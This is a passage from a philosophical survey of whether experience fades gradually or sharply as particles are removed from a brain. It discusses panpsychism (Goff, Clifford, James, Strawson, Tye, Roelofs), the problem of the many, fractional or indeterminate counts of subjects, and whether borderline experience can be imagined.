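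If Frankish is right, the badness of pain should decline as removing particles weakens these reactions. No line would separate systems whose pain matters from systems whose pain doesn't, and he thinks we should ask how to care about a creature rather than whether to care. That still leaves hard cases, such as a system that pulls away from a pin but can no longer want the pain to stop. Illusionists would have to decide from its reactions alone how much its pain matters.

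## Experience that never reaches zero: the panpsychist answer

Panpsychists accept that the intact brain has experience, which illusionists deny. They also hold that the single particle at the other end of the series has experience. Hardly anyone starts out believing this, so panpsychists often argue for it by ruling out the alternatives.

The argument by elimination has three premises:

1. The intact brain has experience, as each of us knows from our own case.
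2. Experience is precise, so every system in the removal series either definitely has some or definitely has none.
3. No single removal takes a system from definitely having experience to definitely having none, because a law of nature that drew the line there would be absurdly arbitrary.

If one particle is removed from the intact brain, premise 3 implies that what remains doesn't definitely lack experience. Premise 2 then implies that it definitely has some. The same reasoning applies to each system after it, down to the last particle.

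This gives panpsychists a better reason to accept the tolerance premise than anyone has for the matching premise about heaps, because they don't rely only on the impression that one particle is too small to matter. Physicalists who accept borderline experience will reject premise 2, so the argument won't persuade them.

"Elimination" is a strong word for what premise 3 achieves, though. Goff's paper on Lot's wife appeared with two commentaries and a reply in Brown's *Consciousness Inside and Out* (2014), and in the reply Goff calls a sudden jump "coherent but improbable". So the argument really compares several options that are all hard to believe. Suppose someone finds a sharp threshold ten times as credible as borderline experience, finds borderline experience ten times as credible as panpsychism, and ignores the possibility that nobody has experience. The three probabilities must add up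 to 1, so they are

$$\frac{100}{111} \approx 0.90, \qquad \frac{10}{111} \approx 0.09, \qquad \frac{1}{111} \approx 0.01.$$

This person should be 90 percent confident that there is a threshold, however odd it seems to them. A panpsychist would have to convince them that the alternatives are even harder to believe than a conscious proton.

### Clifford and James on continuity

The English mathematician William Clifford gave an early version of the argument in *Body and Mind*, a lecture from the 1870s. In people, many nerve signals take a detour through the brain on their way from the senses to the muscles. More of a cat's signals go straight from its eyes to its paws, and the detour is smaller still in simpler animals. But nobody can point to where consciousness entered the line of descent, and Clifford couldn't believe that something so unlike a physical fact had arrived in one enormous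 jump. He concluded that even an amoeba has something of the same nature as our consciousness. Since living matter arose from lifeless matter by continuous processes, he extended this conclusion to every moving particle.

A notice in The Spectator (1878) objected that Clifford believed the most wonderful things on "less than no evidence at all". There may be every gradation between a sea squirt's feeling, if it has any, and a human being's, but this doesn't show that the scale continues below the sea squirt into lifeless matter. Clifford's other step is also weak, because consciousness might have a starting point that nobody can identify. His argument depends mostly on the thought that consciousness is too different from anything physical to have appeared later.

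It isn't clear that Clifford ascribed experience to particles. He wrote that a "quasi-mental fact" accompanies each particle's motion, and he held that in lifeless things the elements of this "mind-stuff" lack the arrangement that consciousness requires. A Portuguese translation of part of his 1878 paper on mind-stuff is titled *Pamprotopsiquismo*, after Chalmers's word for the view that matter has properties that are precursors of consciousness. On such a view, experience could reach zero as particles are removed, even though the remaining particles would still have those properties.

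William James put the case for continuity more forcefully in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). The atoms that once drifted in a nebula now make up our brains, and if we consider only outward facts, evolution has merely rearranged them. With consciousness, something entirely new seems to appear. James thought it did not help to call the first consciousness very faint, and compared this to the girl in the novel *Mr. Midshipman Easy* who excused her illegitimate baby by saying it was very small. The same objection applies to anyone who tries to soften the end of the removal series by making the last drop only $10^{-52}$.

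James therefore thought that a thorough evolutionist should believe in "mind-dust", a speck of consciousness for every atom. But he rejected the theory because he didn't see how the specks could add up to a mind. If you give each of twelve men one word of a sentence, nobody will be conscious of the whole sentence, however hard they concentrate. Likewise, a hundred feelings packed together are still a hundred feelings. If the group had a feeling of its own, that would be a hundred-and-first feeling, a completely new fact of the kind mind-dust was supposed to make unnecessary.

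Herbert Spencer thought he had evidence that feelings combine. People hear slow taps as separate noises, but at more than about sixteen a second the taps merge into a musical tone. Spencer inferred that the feeling of the tone consists of many tiny feelings, one for each tap. James replied that the merging could happen in the nerves. A frog's muscle twitches at each electric shock when the shocks are slow, but stays contracted when they are rapid. The brain might similarly turn thousands of vibrations into one slow process, accompanied by one feeling.

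James also attacked the inference from the whole to its parts. Leibniz had argued that to hear the roar of the sea we must hear each wave a little, because a hundred thousand zeros never make a quantity. James answered that a pound weight can move a balance that an ounce doesn't move. Each ounce helps, but the movement begins only with the full pound. In the same way, every particle in a brain might help produce experience without having any experience itself. This answers Leibniz, but it implies that experience has a threshold, and James admitted that many people would find the resulting breaks in nature intolerable.

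### Strawson on emergence

Strawson, the critic of illusionism, gives a different argument for panpsychism that doesn't depend on small steps. He accepts that some properties emerge from things that lack them, as when molecules that aren't liquid make up liquid water. But we can see why water flows once we understand how its molecules slide past one another. Strawson thinks no such explanation could show how matter with no experience forms a brain that has it. Since brains consist of ordinary matter, he concludes that at least some of that matter must have had experience from the start. According to Goff's *Why Panpsychism doesn't Help Us Explain Consciousness* (2009), Strawson considers panpsychism the only explanation of experience.

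Strawson's argument differs from a sorites because it doesn't depend on small steps. It would still apply if the removal series had only two members, the intact brain and a single particle. A sorites needs differences that seem too small to matter, and this one is huge. But Strawson thinks that no number of particles could produce experience if they all wholly lacked it. Borderline cases don't help against him, because even if experience emerged slowly, through a long stretch of indeterminate cases, it would still have emerged from something that had none.

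Property dualists reject Strawson's claim because they believe in laws that produce experience from matter that lacks it, but they still have to decide how exact those laws are.

Strawson's argument shows at most that some of the smallest particles have experience. Goff calls this weaker view micropsychism, and it doesn't settle whether the last particle left would have experience. If electrons had experience and neutrons didn't, the answer would depend on which was left. A physicalist such as Papineau would reject an earlier step in the argument. If our concept of experience doesn't reveal what experience is, we may be unable to see how matter produces it even though it does.

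### Salt, but perhaps not particles

Goff's argument leads to a different kind of panpsychism. If no slight adjustment to one particle can end experience, Lot's wife still has experience after she becomes a pillar of salt. Goff adds that God could turn a rabbit into a table in the same way, so the table has experience too. Any macroscopic object could be the last stage of such a series, so he concludes that they all have experience.

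In those examples the number of particles stays the same. In a series that removes particles, Goff allows for a law that requires at least four of them, but not for one under which a single particle among seven billion makes the difference. He doesn't say where between those numbers his argument stops being convincing, and the change is presumably gradual.

A simple model shows how this might work. Suppose that experience requires at least $k$ particles, and that simpler laws, with a smaller $k$, are more likely. One way to express this is to give each $k$ the probability

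$$\frac{1}{k(k+1)} = \frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

These probabilities add up to 1, and the probability that the minimum is greater than $K$ is $1/(K+1)$. The chance that one particle is enough is therefore 50 percent, and the chance that the minimum is two, three or four is 30 percent. The chance that it is greater than seven billion is about one in seven billion. Other ways of favoring simple laws would give other numbers, and the model assumes that the law depends on the number of particles. But it fits Goff's judgments fairly well, since it makes a minimum of four a serious possibility but not a minimum in the billions.

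So the argument doesn't establish that experience never reaches zero. Even if it succeeds for every large system in the series, experience could still disappear when only three particles are left, so the Lot's wife example doesn't settle whether a proton has experience.

Panpsychists such as Strawson and Sam Coleman hold nearly the opposite view. They think the fundamental constituents of matter have experience but are reluctant to say the same of large lifeless objects.

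| Does it have experience of its own? | Human being | Pillar of salt | Single particle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goff's argument from Lot's wife | Yes | Yes | Left open |
| Panpsychism about particles | Yes | No, though its particles do | Yes |

On the view in the second row, every particle has experience, so every member of the removal series contains some. But a member may have no experience of its own as a whole. The intact brain has experience, while a speck of dead tissue presumably doesn't, even though each of its particles does. When only one particle remains, that particle is the whole system, so the system would have experience again.

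The change from yes to no must again be either sharp or blurred. Goff thinks his argument is a serious problem for this kind of panpsychism, because the boundary between living and lifeless things is vague.

### What if the salt isn't an object?

Someone might avoid the conclusion that the pillar of salt is conscious by denying that the pillar exists as an object. Perhaps particles make up a further object only under special conditions, such as when they form a living organism. The salt would then be only a great many particles, and there would be no pillar to have experiences.

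Goff replies that the particles can't stop forming an object before they stop forming a conscious one, because a conscious object is an object. He also rejects the idea that both stop at the same exact step, because he finds such precision as implausible in laws about objects as in laws about experience.

The remaining possibility is that experience ends at an exact moment while the object lasts longer and ends vaguely. This would require one slight adjustment to end experience, which Goff has already rejected. So just after the supposed last moment of experience, the particles still form a conscious object, and therefore an object. The same is true after each further adjustment until God has finished making the salt, so the particles never stop forming an object.

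If Goff is right, any large enough collection of particles forms an object with its own experience, even a collection of one grain of salt from every kitchen in Paris. He again makes an exception for tiny collections, since a law might require at least four particles to form an object. He says that similar arguments by David Lewis and Theodore Sider strongly influenced this part of the paper. Goff ends up with far more objects than most people believe in, whereas Unger used small steps to argue that there are no ordinary objects.

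The reply relies on the claim that basic laws can't depend on one particle among billions. A property dualist who is willing to accept a law of that kind for experience could accept one for objects too, and wouldn't need to believe that salt is conscious.

### Setting common sense aside

Goff expects readers to find an exact law more attractive once they realize the alternative is that salt is conscious. He therefore argues that the strangeness of panpsychism shouldn't count for much against it. Panpsychists believe in more experience than other people do, but they don't add a new kind of thing to the world. He thinks the objection is really that panpsychism conflicts with ordinary opinion, and scientists don't abandon a theory because the average person finds it weird.

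Lewis defended a role for common sense in metaphysics. He argued that simplicity and elegance alone can't make a theory believable, so philosophers with limited powers should start from what they already believe and change it cautiously. Goff replies that this is good advice only for people who have nothing better to start from. Property dualists think they have something better, because they accept transparency, the claim that having the concept of consciousness reveals what consciousness is. Each is also certain of being conscious. Goff advises them to start with what they can't doubt and then accept whatever it makes most probable.

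A physicalist who rejects transparency doesn't have this starting point, so Goff's argument gives them no reason to ignore common sense. Even a property dualist can't learn about salt directly from being certain of their own experience. To reach a conclusion about salt, the dualist also needs all the premises about vagueness and laws, and each of those can be doubted.

Goff later defended panpsychism against the charge that it is crazy by noting that relativity and Darwinism conflict with common sense too. *Simply Panpsychism* (2016), a critical response to him, questions whether common sense has a settled view of what is conscious, since people shout at their cars and readily suppose that robots could be conscious. More importantly, relativity and Darwinism were accepted because they explained observations. Astronomers can measure how much the Sun bends starlight, but no measurement would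 come out differently if the salt had no experience.

### Running the argument backward

Brown notes in his introduction that readers who find panpsychism too hard to believe can treat Goff's paper as an argument against property dualism. They can do this because, if the premises imply that the salt is conscious and it isn't, at least one premise is false. Goff says that a property dualist might respond by looking again for a flaw in the arguments against physicalism.

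Sleep gives a more specific reason to doubt the conclusion. A sleeping brain is a large object, so if Goff is right it has experience all night, as does a brain under deep anesthesia. Robinson remarks that it would be amazing if we could establish this by armchair reflection. A panpsychist can reply that the sleeper has lost only the human kind of experience, and that what remains is too simple to remember or report. This reply is consistent, but it implies that our ordinary evidence that people are unconscious shows only that they lack the human kind of experience.

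Robinson thinks property dualists can explain how we lose consciousness without any jump. He imagines someone whose only experience is a pure tone that gradually grows fainter. As it does, the pattern of brain activity behind it becomes harder to distinguish from the random firing of neurons, which he calls neural noise. When the pattern is gone, the tone is gone too, and the person no longer has any experience. Goff replies, as he did to Simon, that a particular experience can change gradually but having experience at all cannot. He concludes that property dualists who value continuity should take consciousness to be "everywhere or nowhere".

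Simon doubts that panpsychism would make the laws simpler. Even if everything has experience, something must determine which experience goes with which arrangement of particles, and very slight physical changes will still change the experience. He grants that panpsychists would have an advantage if they could derive a large object's experience from that of its particles, but Goff's paper doesn't defend that kind of panpsychism. Goff's best answer is that his laws would at least have no jumps. That is an advantage, but a smaller one than the contrast with the balloon suggests, because laws for the experience of salt, tables and brains might still be extremely complicated.

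### Could a physicalist accept the conclusion?

A physicalist could agree that experience never reaches zero by identifying it with a physical property that all matter has, such as energy. But then experience would have no special connection with brains, and discoveries about attention, memory or anesthesia would not be about experience. Physicalists usually propose properties that salt doesn't have, such as making information available throughout a brain.

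Tye tries to keep more of physicalism. He holds that all the simplest physical things have a precise property, which he calls consciousness*. An ordinary conscious state involves consciousness*, but it must also represent something and be available to guide thought and action. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Tye thinks this respects the spirit of physicalism, because consciousness* is the same in every simple thing and doesn't interfere with physical laws. The reviewer found it hard to see how the view avoids Tye's own objections to its rivals. Tye's view also gives up physicalism as Goff defines it, because it puts a special ingredient of experience at the fundamental level.

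### What is it like to be a particle?

Clifford said that the mental side of a particle's motion must be inconceivably simple. Critics can fairly ask what this means. A proton presumably has no experience of color, sound or pain, no thoughts, and no memory of the moment before. If we take all of these away from an experience and say only that it is very simple, we have said hardly anything about it.

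One reply is that we can't say what it is like for a bat to find a moth by its echo either, yet most people believe there is something it is like. But a bat has a brain and complicated behavior, which at least suggest what its experience might be about, while a proton has nothing comparable.

A better reply starts from Goff's point, in *The Phenomenal Bonding Solution to the Combination Problem*, that physics describes what fundamental things are disposed to do. Physics describes an electron's mass by how the electron resists acceleration and attracts other masses, and its charge by what it repels and attracts. It doesn't describe what the electron is like in itself. Panpsychists propose that the electron's inner nature is a form of experience. This gives the particle's experience a place in the world, even if nobody can describe it.

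It still doesn't determine which experience the particle has. In his 2009 paper, Goff imagines a physical duplicate of himself in which every particle feels itchy, and another in which every particle has an experience of smelling roast beef. All three would behave identically, so no experiment could distinguish them. Goff invented these twins to argue a different point, that the itchy twin could scream when stabbed without feeling any pain, even though all his particles have experience.

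### Goff's later work

When Goff wrote about the itchy twin, he found panpsychism extremely counterintuitive and argued that it did not help explain human or animal experience. He later changed his mind about its merits. In the phenomenal bonding paper, he calls it highly probable that fundamental physical entities are conscious, a claim that the argument from Lot's wife left open. In *Are Roses Really Red?* (2022), he defends panpsychism as the simplest theory that accounts for both consciousness and the findings of science.

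Goff (2023), in *Science vs. Scientism in Consciousness Research*, names his 2017 book *Consciousness and Fundamental Reality* as perhaps the most detailed version of his case. He has also returned to the question of his 2009 paper, *Why Panpsychism doesn't Help Us Explain Consciousness*. Goff's 2024 article has the title *How Exactly Does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?*

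## Which collections of particles have experience? The same problem within panpsychism

Most panpsychists think that every particle has experience but that not every collection of particles does. A football crowd contains thousands of excited people, yet most of us doubt that the crowd itself feels anything. Panpsychists still have to say which systems in the removal series have experience themselves and which are only collections of things that do.

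Let $W(n)$ mean that the system with $n$ particles, as a whole, has its own experience. Most panpsychists hold that $W(n)$ is true for the intact brain, false for a dead speck of a million atoms, and true again for the last remaining particle.

The change back to yes is easy to accept if it happens at the very last step, since there is an obvious difference between one particle and two. The earlier change is the old puzzle again. Somewhere a person's experience gives way to a huge number of tiny ones, and a single particle seems too small to bring this about:

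$$\text{for every } n \text{ from 2 to } N,\ \text{if } W(n) \text{ then } W(n-1).$$

Together with $W(N)$, this premise implies that the dead speck has an experience of its own. Someone who rejects the premise and accepts a sharp line may have to accept a very large jump in the number of experiencers. Suppose that particles have no separate experiences while they form part of a person. If the person's experience ends when $10^{25}$ particles are left, removing one particle increases the number of experiencers from one to about $10^{25}$.

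### Every collection has an experience

One response is to accept that the speck has experience and say the same about every other collection of particles. Schwitzgebel asks panpsychists whether, if an electron has experience, every pair of electrons does too, and whether every set of particles in the universe does, however scattered.

There are a great many such sets. In a universe with only three particles, A, B and C, particle A would belong to four collections: A alone, A with B, A with C, and all three. Each of the other particles is either in the collection or not, so in a universe of $M$ particles each one belongs to $2^{M-1}$ collections. The observable universe has about $10^{80}$ particles, which gives

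$$2^{10^{80}-1} \approx 10^{3 \times 10^{79}}.$$

Writing this number out in full would take about one digit for every three particles in the universe. Every particle in your brain would belong to that many experiencers.

Schwitzgebel expects most panpsychists to want fewer, but the philosopher Luke Roelofs accepts them all. Roelofs's doctoral thesis, *Combining Minds* (2015), explores the idea that a composite thing could be conscious because of the consciousness of its parts and the relations among them. A 2019 book with the same main title applies this idea to panpsychism. Schwitzgebel's (2021) review of *Combining Minds* explains the idea by comparing experience with mass. A person might weigh 70 kilograms, their brain 1.5 kilograms, and an electron in that brain about $9 \times 10^{-31}$ kilograms. All three can have mass at once, because the mass of the whole consists of the masses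 of its parts. Roelofs thinks experience works in roughly the same way.

Roelofs relies mainly on two principles. The first is that a whole has every experience that any of its parts has. The second is that at least one of the basic physical relations between particles unites their experiences into a larger one. Roelofs answers James's objection about the hundred-and-first feeling by saying that the larger feeling is just the hundred feelings standing in the right relations. On this view, we don't notice the experiences of individual electrons because they blend together and because introspection isn't precise enough to pick them out.

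Many people would object that experiences are private, so two subjects can't share the very same one. Roelofs replies that the objection is convincing for two separate people but much less so for subjects that overlap, such as two minds that share a region of one brain.

On this view, no collection in the removal series loses its experience. If someone takes a particle out of a brain and puts it in a jar, the collection of that particle and the rest of the brain still exists and still has an experience. Its parts are only less well connected than before. The experience becomes less organized as more particles are removed, so there doesn't have to be a sharp change at any particular step.

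Roelofs calls experiencers that resemble people "intelligent subjects" and admits that the term is vague. Schwitzgebel suggests that if this is what "conscious" ought to mean, panpsychists must again choose between a sharp line and a blurred one. But this vagueness is fairly harmless, because it concerns how well organized an experience is, not whether there is one, and hardly anyone thinks good organization needs an exact boundary.

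The generous view therefore escapes the removal argument, but it has the implausible consequence that Schwitzgebel's left shoe and Jupiter together have an experience of their own. Schwitzgebel is more confident that electrons lack experience than he is in any philosophical argument that they have it. He still gives panpsychism a small chance of being true, because he thinks every well-developed theory of consciousness has some bizarre consequence.

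### Tye's theory: experience that passes from the parts to the whole

Panpsychists who want fewer experiencers need a rule for which wholes have experience. Michael Tye proposes one in *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* (2021) and defends a later version in the essay *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Panpsychism* (2023). Tye holds that experience is precise but that every plausible physical basis for it is vague. He also finds it very hard to believe that something new, precise and non-physical suddenly appeared during evolution. He concludes that it was there from the beginning, in the smallest constituents of matter.

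Tye explains consciousness*, the precise property that he ascribes to the smallest things, by comparison with belief. You can believe that it will rain or want it to rain, and the content is the same in both cases. Some further feature makes the one state a belief, and Tye calls this feature belief*. A belief is a state that has both belief* and a content. Similarly, he thinks, a conscious state has both consciousness* and a content:

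$$\text{experience of red} = \text{consciousness*} + \text{representation of red}.$$

Consciousness* has no content and comes in only one kind, so it is the same in every electron. This lets Tye avoid the combination problem, the problem of how the simple experiences of particles could add up to an experience like ours. An experience of red has its particular character because the brain state represents red, so he doesn't have to build the look of red from anything in the particles.

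Tye still has to explain how the brain state comes to have consciousness*. He says that it passes from the parts to the whole when the parts have the right arrangement. Graceful dancers may or may not form a graceful ensemble, depending on how they move together. In the 2021 theory, the right arrangement is a state that represents something and is "poised" to guide action and deliberation. In the later essay, he uses global workspace theory to identify these states as the ones whose contents the brain broadcasts widely to the systems for reporting, reasoning, remembering and planning. A rock has no such states, so it has no experience, although its particles are conscious*.

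In the removal series, the brain would therefore keep its consciousness* as long as it had poised representations. After that, only the separate particles would be conscious*. Whether the last particle has experience depends on how one understands the theory. Tye says consciousness* isn't enough to make a state conscious. But Papineau, reviewing the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes consciousness* as a basic "what-it's-likeness". If there is something it is like to be the particle, it has experience in the ordinary philosophical sense.

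Papineau objects mainly to the transfer, because whether a representation is poised can be vague, as Tye himself admits. If consciousness* is precise, some borderline arrangements must receive it while very similar ones must not, and the choice seems arbitrary. Tye rejects physicalism and Russellian monism because neither provides a non-arbitrary line between conscious and non-conscious systems. Papineau can't see why the same fault should rule out those views but not Tye's.

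In his later essay, Tye replies that consciousness* passes to the whole only when the whole *definitely* meets the condition. He imagines a nightclub that admits only good-looking people. Someone who is borderline good-looking doesn't get in, so nobody is ever on the borderline between being in the club and outside it.

The nightclub example shows how a vague condition can have a precise result, but the result is still arbitrary. Suppose people line up outside in order of looks, each almost indistinguishable from the next. The doorman must turn away somebody who looks practically the same as the last person he let in. Similarly, in the removal series, a brain with $k$ particles would be definitely poised and one with $k-1$ particles would not, so that one particle would determine whether the whole had any experience. If "definitely poised" is itself vague, Tye's condition doesn't give a precise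 result.

So Tye ends up with a sharp threshold. He improves on the property dualist in one respect, because the particles on both sides of the threshold are conscious* and nothing of a new kind appears there. But Goff's objection to a law that depends on one particle among billions applies equally to a law about when consciousness* passes to a whole.

Goff suggested to Tye that the transfer might be universal, so that every complex thing is conscious* but only some are conscious. This would remove the threshold. Tye replies that consciousness* is supposed to distinguish conscious states from all others, which it couldn't do if everything had it. But on his own theory every electron already has consciousness* without having a conscious state, which weakens this reply.

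### The problem of the many

A different difficulty arises when the first particle is removed from a living brain. Almost everyone will agree that the remainder, a brain missing one particle, has experience. But the remainder already existed inside the brain before the removal, with the same particles in the same arrangement. If it has experience afterward, why didn't it have experience before?

If it did, the brain contained at least two experiencers, the whole and the remainder. The same reasoning applies to whichever atom we choose to leave out, so there are $1.4 \times 10^{26}$ remainders that each lack a different atom. Leaving out two atoms at a time gives about

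$$\frac{(1.4 \times 10^{26})^2}{2} \approx 10^{52}$$

more.

In 1980, Peter Unger introduced the general puzzle, which he called the problem of the many. A cloud has no clear edge, so millions of slightly different collections of droplets are equally good candidates for being the cloud. It seems that either all of them are clouds or none is. In *The Mental Problems of the Many* (2004), Unger extended the puzzle to minds and used it to argue against the view that each of us is a complicated, wholly physical thing.

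This puzzle relies much less on the tolerance premise than the sorites argument does. It needs the premise only for the first few removals, where it is hardest to doubt, so it doesn't matter where experience ends after that or whether it ends sharply. But the puzzle also assumes that experience is intrinsic, meaning that whether a thing has experience depends only on what happens inside it.

Someone might object that the missing particle used to push and pull on its neighbors, so the remainder isn't quite the same afterward. Cutter, in *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism*, avoids this problem by imagining a brain in a vat with one neuron fewer than yours. A computer does everything the missing neuron would have done, so the brain in the vat is exactly like the part of your brain that excludes that neuron. If physicalism is true, the brain in the vat presumably has experience.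 If experience is also intrinsic, that part of your brain has experience too.

The philosopher Ted Sider denies that experience is intrinsic, and compares being conscious to being a house. Everything in a house except one window would make a house on its own, but while the window is in place, we don't count the rest as a second house. Perhaps a thing likewise counts as conscious only if it isn't a large part of something else that is internally suited to be conscious. The rest of a brain would then become conscious when a particle was removed, because it would no longer be part of a larger brain.

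Cutter thinks this is a trick. If you are in terrible pain, the remainder is internally just like something in terrible pain, and whatever makes that state bad is presumably in the remainder too. Refusing to call it "pain" until a particle leaves wouldn't make the remainder any better off. Houses are different, since it isn't good or bad for a pile of bricks to count as a house. Cutter's reply is convincing for anyone who thinks pain is bad because of how it feels, but someone with a purely functional account of pain can resist it.

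The problem comes from near-copies of the whole brain, and philosophers who aren't panpsychists have to account for those too. The tiny experiences that panpsychists ascribe to particles don't create it. Cutter points out that we can accept them and still hold that each human body contains only one being with a *rich* experience. On Roelofs's view, all the near-copies have experience. Goff's argument from Lot's wife implies the same, because on his view a brain minus one atom is certainly a large enough collection of particles to have experience.

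### Does it matter how many there are?

If each of these experiencers counts morally, there are strange consequences for ordinary decisions. Jonathan Simon has pointed out that larger people would contain many more of them than smaller people, so if we could relieve only one person's pain, we should choose the larger person.

In *Why Aren't I Part of a Whale?*, David Builes and Caspar Hare note that one of them weighs about 20 kilograms more than the other and so has about $2 \times 10^{27}$ more atoms. Each additional atom at least doubles the number of parts a body has, so the heavier author has at least $2^{2 \times 10^{27}}$ times as many parts. Not all of these parts would be conscious, but the heavier body would still contain vastly more experiencers.

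Builes and Hare use this to argue that the many experiencers don't exist. If these existed, nearly all experiencers on Earth would be parts of the largest whale, so you would expect to be part of that whale. You aren't, which seems to be strong evidence that the theory is false.

The two authors reject different steps of the argument. The lighter author thinks that learning which body you are in shouldn't change your confidence in a general theory about the world. The heavier author thinks that all the experiencers in one body are aware of exactly the same things, so when you ask which experiencer you are, you should treat each body as one possibility, however many experiencers it contains.

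Roelofs suggests that when two experiencers overlap almost completely, we should perhaps count them as one for moral purposes, just as we would count one cloud in the sky. Cutter considers the similar idea that they share a single pain, and that the number of pains is what matters. He objects that if one person is in pain, it would be worse to make a second person feel the very same pain. That seems true of two separate people, but much less obvious for a brain and the same brain minus an atom.

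### Materialism and many experiencers

In *Materialism and Mental Manyism* (*Ergo*, 2025), Segal argues that materialism about human beings, the view that we are wholly material objects, implies that there are millions of experiencers wherever we thought there was one. Property dualists and panpsychists can be materialists in this sense, since a material object may have non-physical properties, so the argument isn't limited to physicalists. Segal thinks the conclusion is absurd and that we should therefore doubt materialism.

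Most philosophers don't believe there are millions of trees where we see one, and they have ways of avoiding that result. Segal tries to show that two of the best don't work for experience. A supervaluationist says that the word "tree" is vague and that each way of making it precise selects exactly one of the overlapping candidates. So it is true that there is one tree, although no candidate is definitely that tree.

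Segal gives three reasons why this is harder to say about experience:

- If experience is precise, there are no different ways of making "conscious" precise.
- Nothing in the meaning of "conscious" prevents two overlapping things from both being conscious, just as two overlapping things can both be blue.
- When I think "I am conscious", the word "I" picks out the thinker of that thought. Something is therefore definitely conscious, and so is everything that differs from it only by an atom or so.

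The other reply is that a person is a vague object. Some atoms are definitely parts of you, some definitely aren't, and for the rest there is no fact about whether they are. On this view, there is only one person in your chair, and no exact collection of particles is definitely that person.

Segal supposes that one of the exact collections forms an object, and that it is indeterminate whether you are that object. If you definitely have experience and the object definitely lacks it, you and the object are definitely different things, which contradicts the supposition. So the object doesn't definitely lack experience. But if experience is precise, whatever doesn't definitely lack it definitely has it. The same argument applies to every other collection, so there are again millions of experiencers.

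A defender can deny that the exact collections form objects, as the philosopher Peter van Inwagen does. Segal argues that this can't be *definitely* true, because for each collection it is indeterminate whether it forms you. It would then be indeterminate whether millions of experiencers are in your chair. Segal finds that nearly as bad, because nobody would know how to decide whether to donate a kidney, which would risk the lives of any such experiencers.

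The argument against vague objects depends on experience being precise. Segal's argument against the supervaluationist requires only one of three claims: that experience is precise, that it is intrinsic, or that "I" has a definite reference. A physicalist who accepts borderline experience can escape both arguments by rejecting all three claims, but that is a lot to reject. Panpsychists who argue from the precision of experience, as Goff and Tye do, cannot escape this way if they also think that people are material objects.

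Cutter thinks dualists handle this problem better. A substance dualist can say that each body has just one immaterial subject. A property dualist can say that the laws of nature give experience only to the largest suitable system, so the whole animal has it and its parts don't. Panpsychists could adopt a similar law. But the law would have to specify exactly where the largest suitable system ends, so one atom at the edge of a body could determine which object had the experience.

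### One subject, many, or something in between

Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) argue in *When Counting Conscious Subjects* that the number of experiencers need not be a definite whole number, although the arguments so far have assumed that it always is. They use "subject" to mean a bundle of experiences that occur together, such as the warmth of tea, the taste of a cake and a childhood memory.

They take one of their main cases from Roelofs. It reverses the gradual division of a brain: a surgeon joins two people's brains one neural connection at a time until there is a single subject. Roelofs can say that the number of subjects never changes, because every combination of particles was a subject already. Anyone who thinks that two subjects became one must again choose between an exact connection and a stage with no definite whole number of subjects. Schwitzgebel and Nelson prefer the gradual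 answer, because most theories base experience on processes that can overlap or connect to any degree. (Integrated information theory is an exception, but they think its exact counts depend implausibly on tiny differences in structure.)

Schwitzgebel and Nelson distinguish two ways in which the number of subjects could fail to be a whole number. It might be indeterminate whether there is one subject or two, or the number might be exact but fractional. Suppose that a global workspace of size 1,000 gives no subject and one of size 2,000 gives exactly one. If the number rises evenly with size, a workspace of size 1,359 gives 0.359 of a subject. This resembles Bostrom's fractional quantities of experience. Schwitzgebel and Nelson admit that most philosophers find fractional subjects harder to accept than indeterminacy.

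Subjects might also overlap. Imagine two alien brains that share a little tissue and a single experience, the faint sound of a distant motor. Each has a million other experiences of its own, so there are plausibly two subjects. Now imagine that they share a million experiences, and each has only one of its own, a green dot for one and a red dot for the other, which never occur together. That looks more like one slightly divided subject. If the brains slowly fuse, the first case gradually turns into the second, and somewhere in between, neither "one" nor "two" seems like the right number of subjects.

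A panpsychist could describe the removal series in the same way. The bonds between the particles' experiences would weaken, and for a long stretch there would be no definite number of subjects. The person's experience wouldn't split into $10^{25}$ tiny ones at a single step.

Vague unity is harder for some panpsychists to accept than for most physicalists. Schwitzgebel and Nelson point out that three claims can't all be true: nothing fundamental is vague, the unity of experience is fundamental, and unity can be vague. Physicalists usually deny that unity is fundamental. But a panpsychist who explains a person's experience by a basic relation that unites the experiences of particles has made unity fundamental, and so must either accept that something fundamental is vague or say that unity has an exact degree after each particle is removed. If the degree is exact and the particles end up completely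 separate, there must still be a removal at which the last of the unity disappears.

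## Does failure to imagine borderline experience show there is none?

Even someone who accepts that unity can be vague may find it impossible to imagine vague experience. Two half-joined minds would be strange, but there would definitely be some feeling, whereas in a borderline case of experience it would be indeterminate whether there was any feeling at all. Many philosophers can't conceive of such a case and conclude that there are none. If they are right, it is never indeterminate whether experience remains as particles are removed, and physicalists lose the answer that suits them best.

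Intuitively, dim experience is still experience, just as a dim light is still on. In *The Negative Semantic Argument*, Carruthers applies this intuition to a patient as the anesthetic takes effect. The patient may be only just awake, but being only just awake definitely feels like something. Schwitzgebel now defends borderline experience, but he once found it hard to imagine. In a 2009 blog post, *One reason I'm worried about my concept*, he wrote that he could imagine it being vague whether a bottle is in a backpack, because the bottle might be hanging half out, but he couldn't see how it could be vague whether a creature has experience.

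Remembered examples don't seem to help us imagine borderline experience. A reader of Schwitzgebel's post *On the Apparent Inconceivability of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (2021) described hearing the surgeon and the anesthesiologist talk during retinal surgery under a local anesthetic, but only in patches and without taking in what they said. Schwitzgebel answered that if there was even a little experience, it was a clear case of consciousness. There might have been borderline moments too, but they would have been very hard to notice or describe.

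The intuition also makes it seem wrong to settle borderline cases by choice. We could choose the number of hairs below which a man counts as bald, but Chalmers says that whether a mouse or a virus has experience is not for us to stipulate. Chin (2015), in *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness*, quotes this remark but partly disagrees. He argues that when scientists find several overlapping kinds among conscious creatures, they may legitimately choose which one the word "consciousness" refers to.

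Comparing experience to a lamp illustrates the belief that experience is precise but gives little reason to hold it. An iron poker in a fire begins to glow at roughly 525 degrees Celsius, but there is no exact temperature at which it goes from dark to glowing. We could remove the boundary by counting infrared radiation as light, but then every poker would always be giving off light, even in a cold room, which is more like panpsychism than like a sharp threshold.

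The way people use the word "conscious" doesn't settle the matter either. Simon, in *Vagueness and Zombies* (2017), accepts that experience can vary in intensity but denies that it can be partly true that someone has experience. Lee and Mankowitz suggest that "conscious" sometimes works like "wet", which fits this view well because anything slightly wet is wet. But "wet" has borderline cases too. A table with a puddle on it is wet, and a table with one water molecule on it presumably isn't. So a word can apply to anything that has at least some of a property, even though it is vague what counts as having some.

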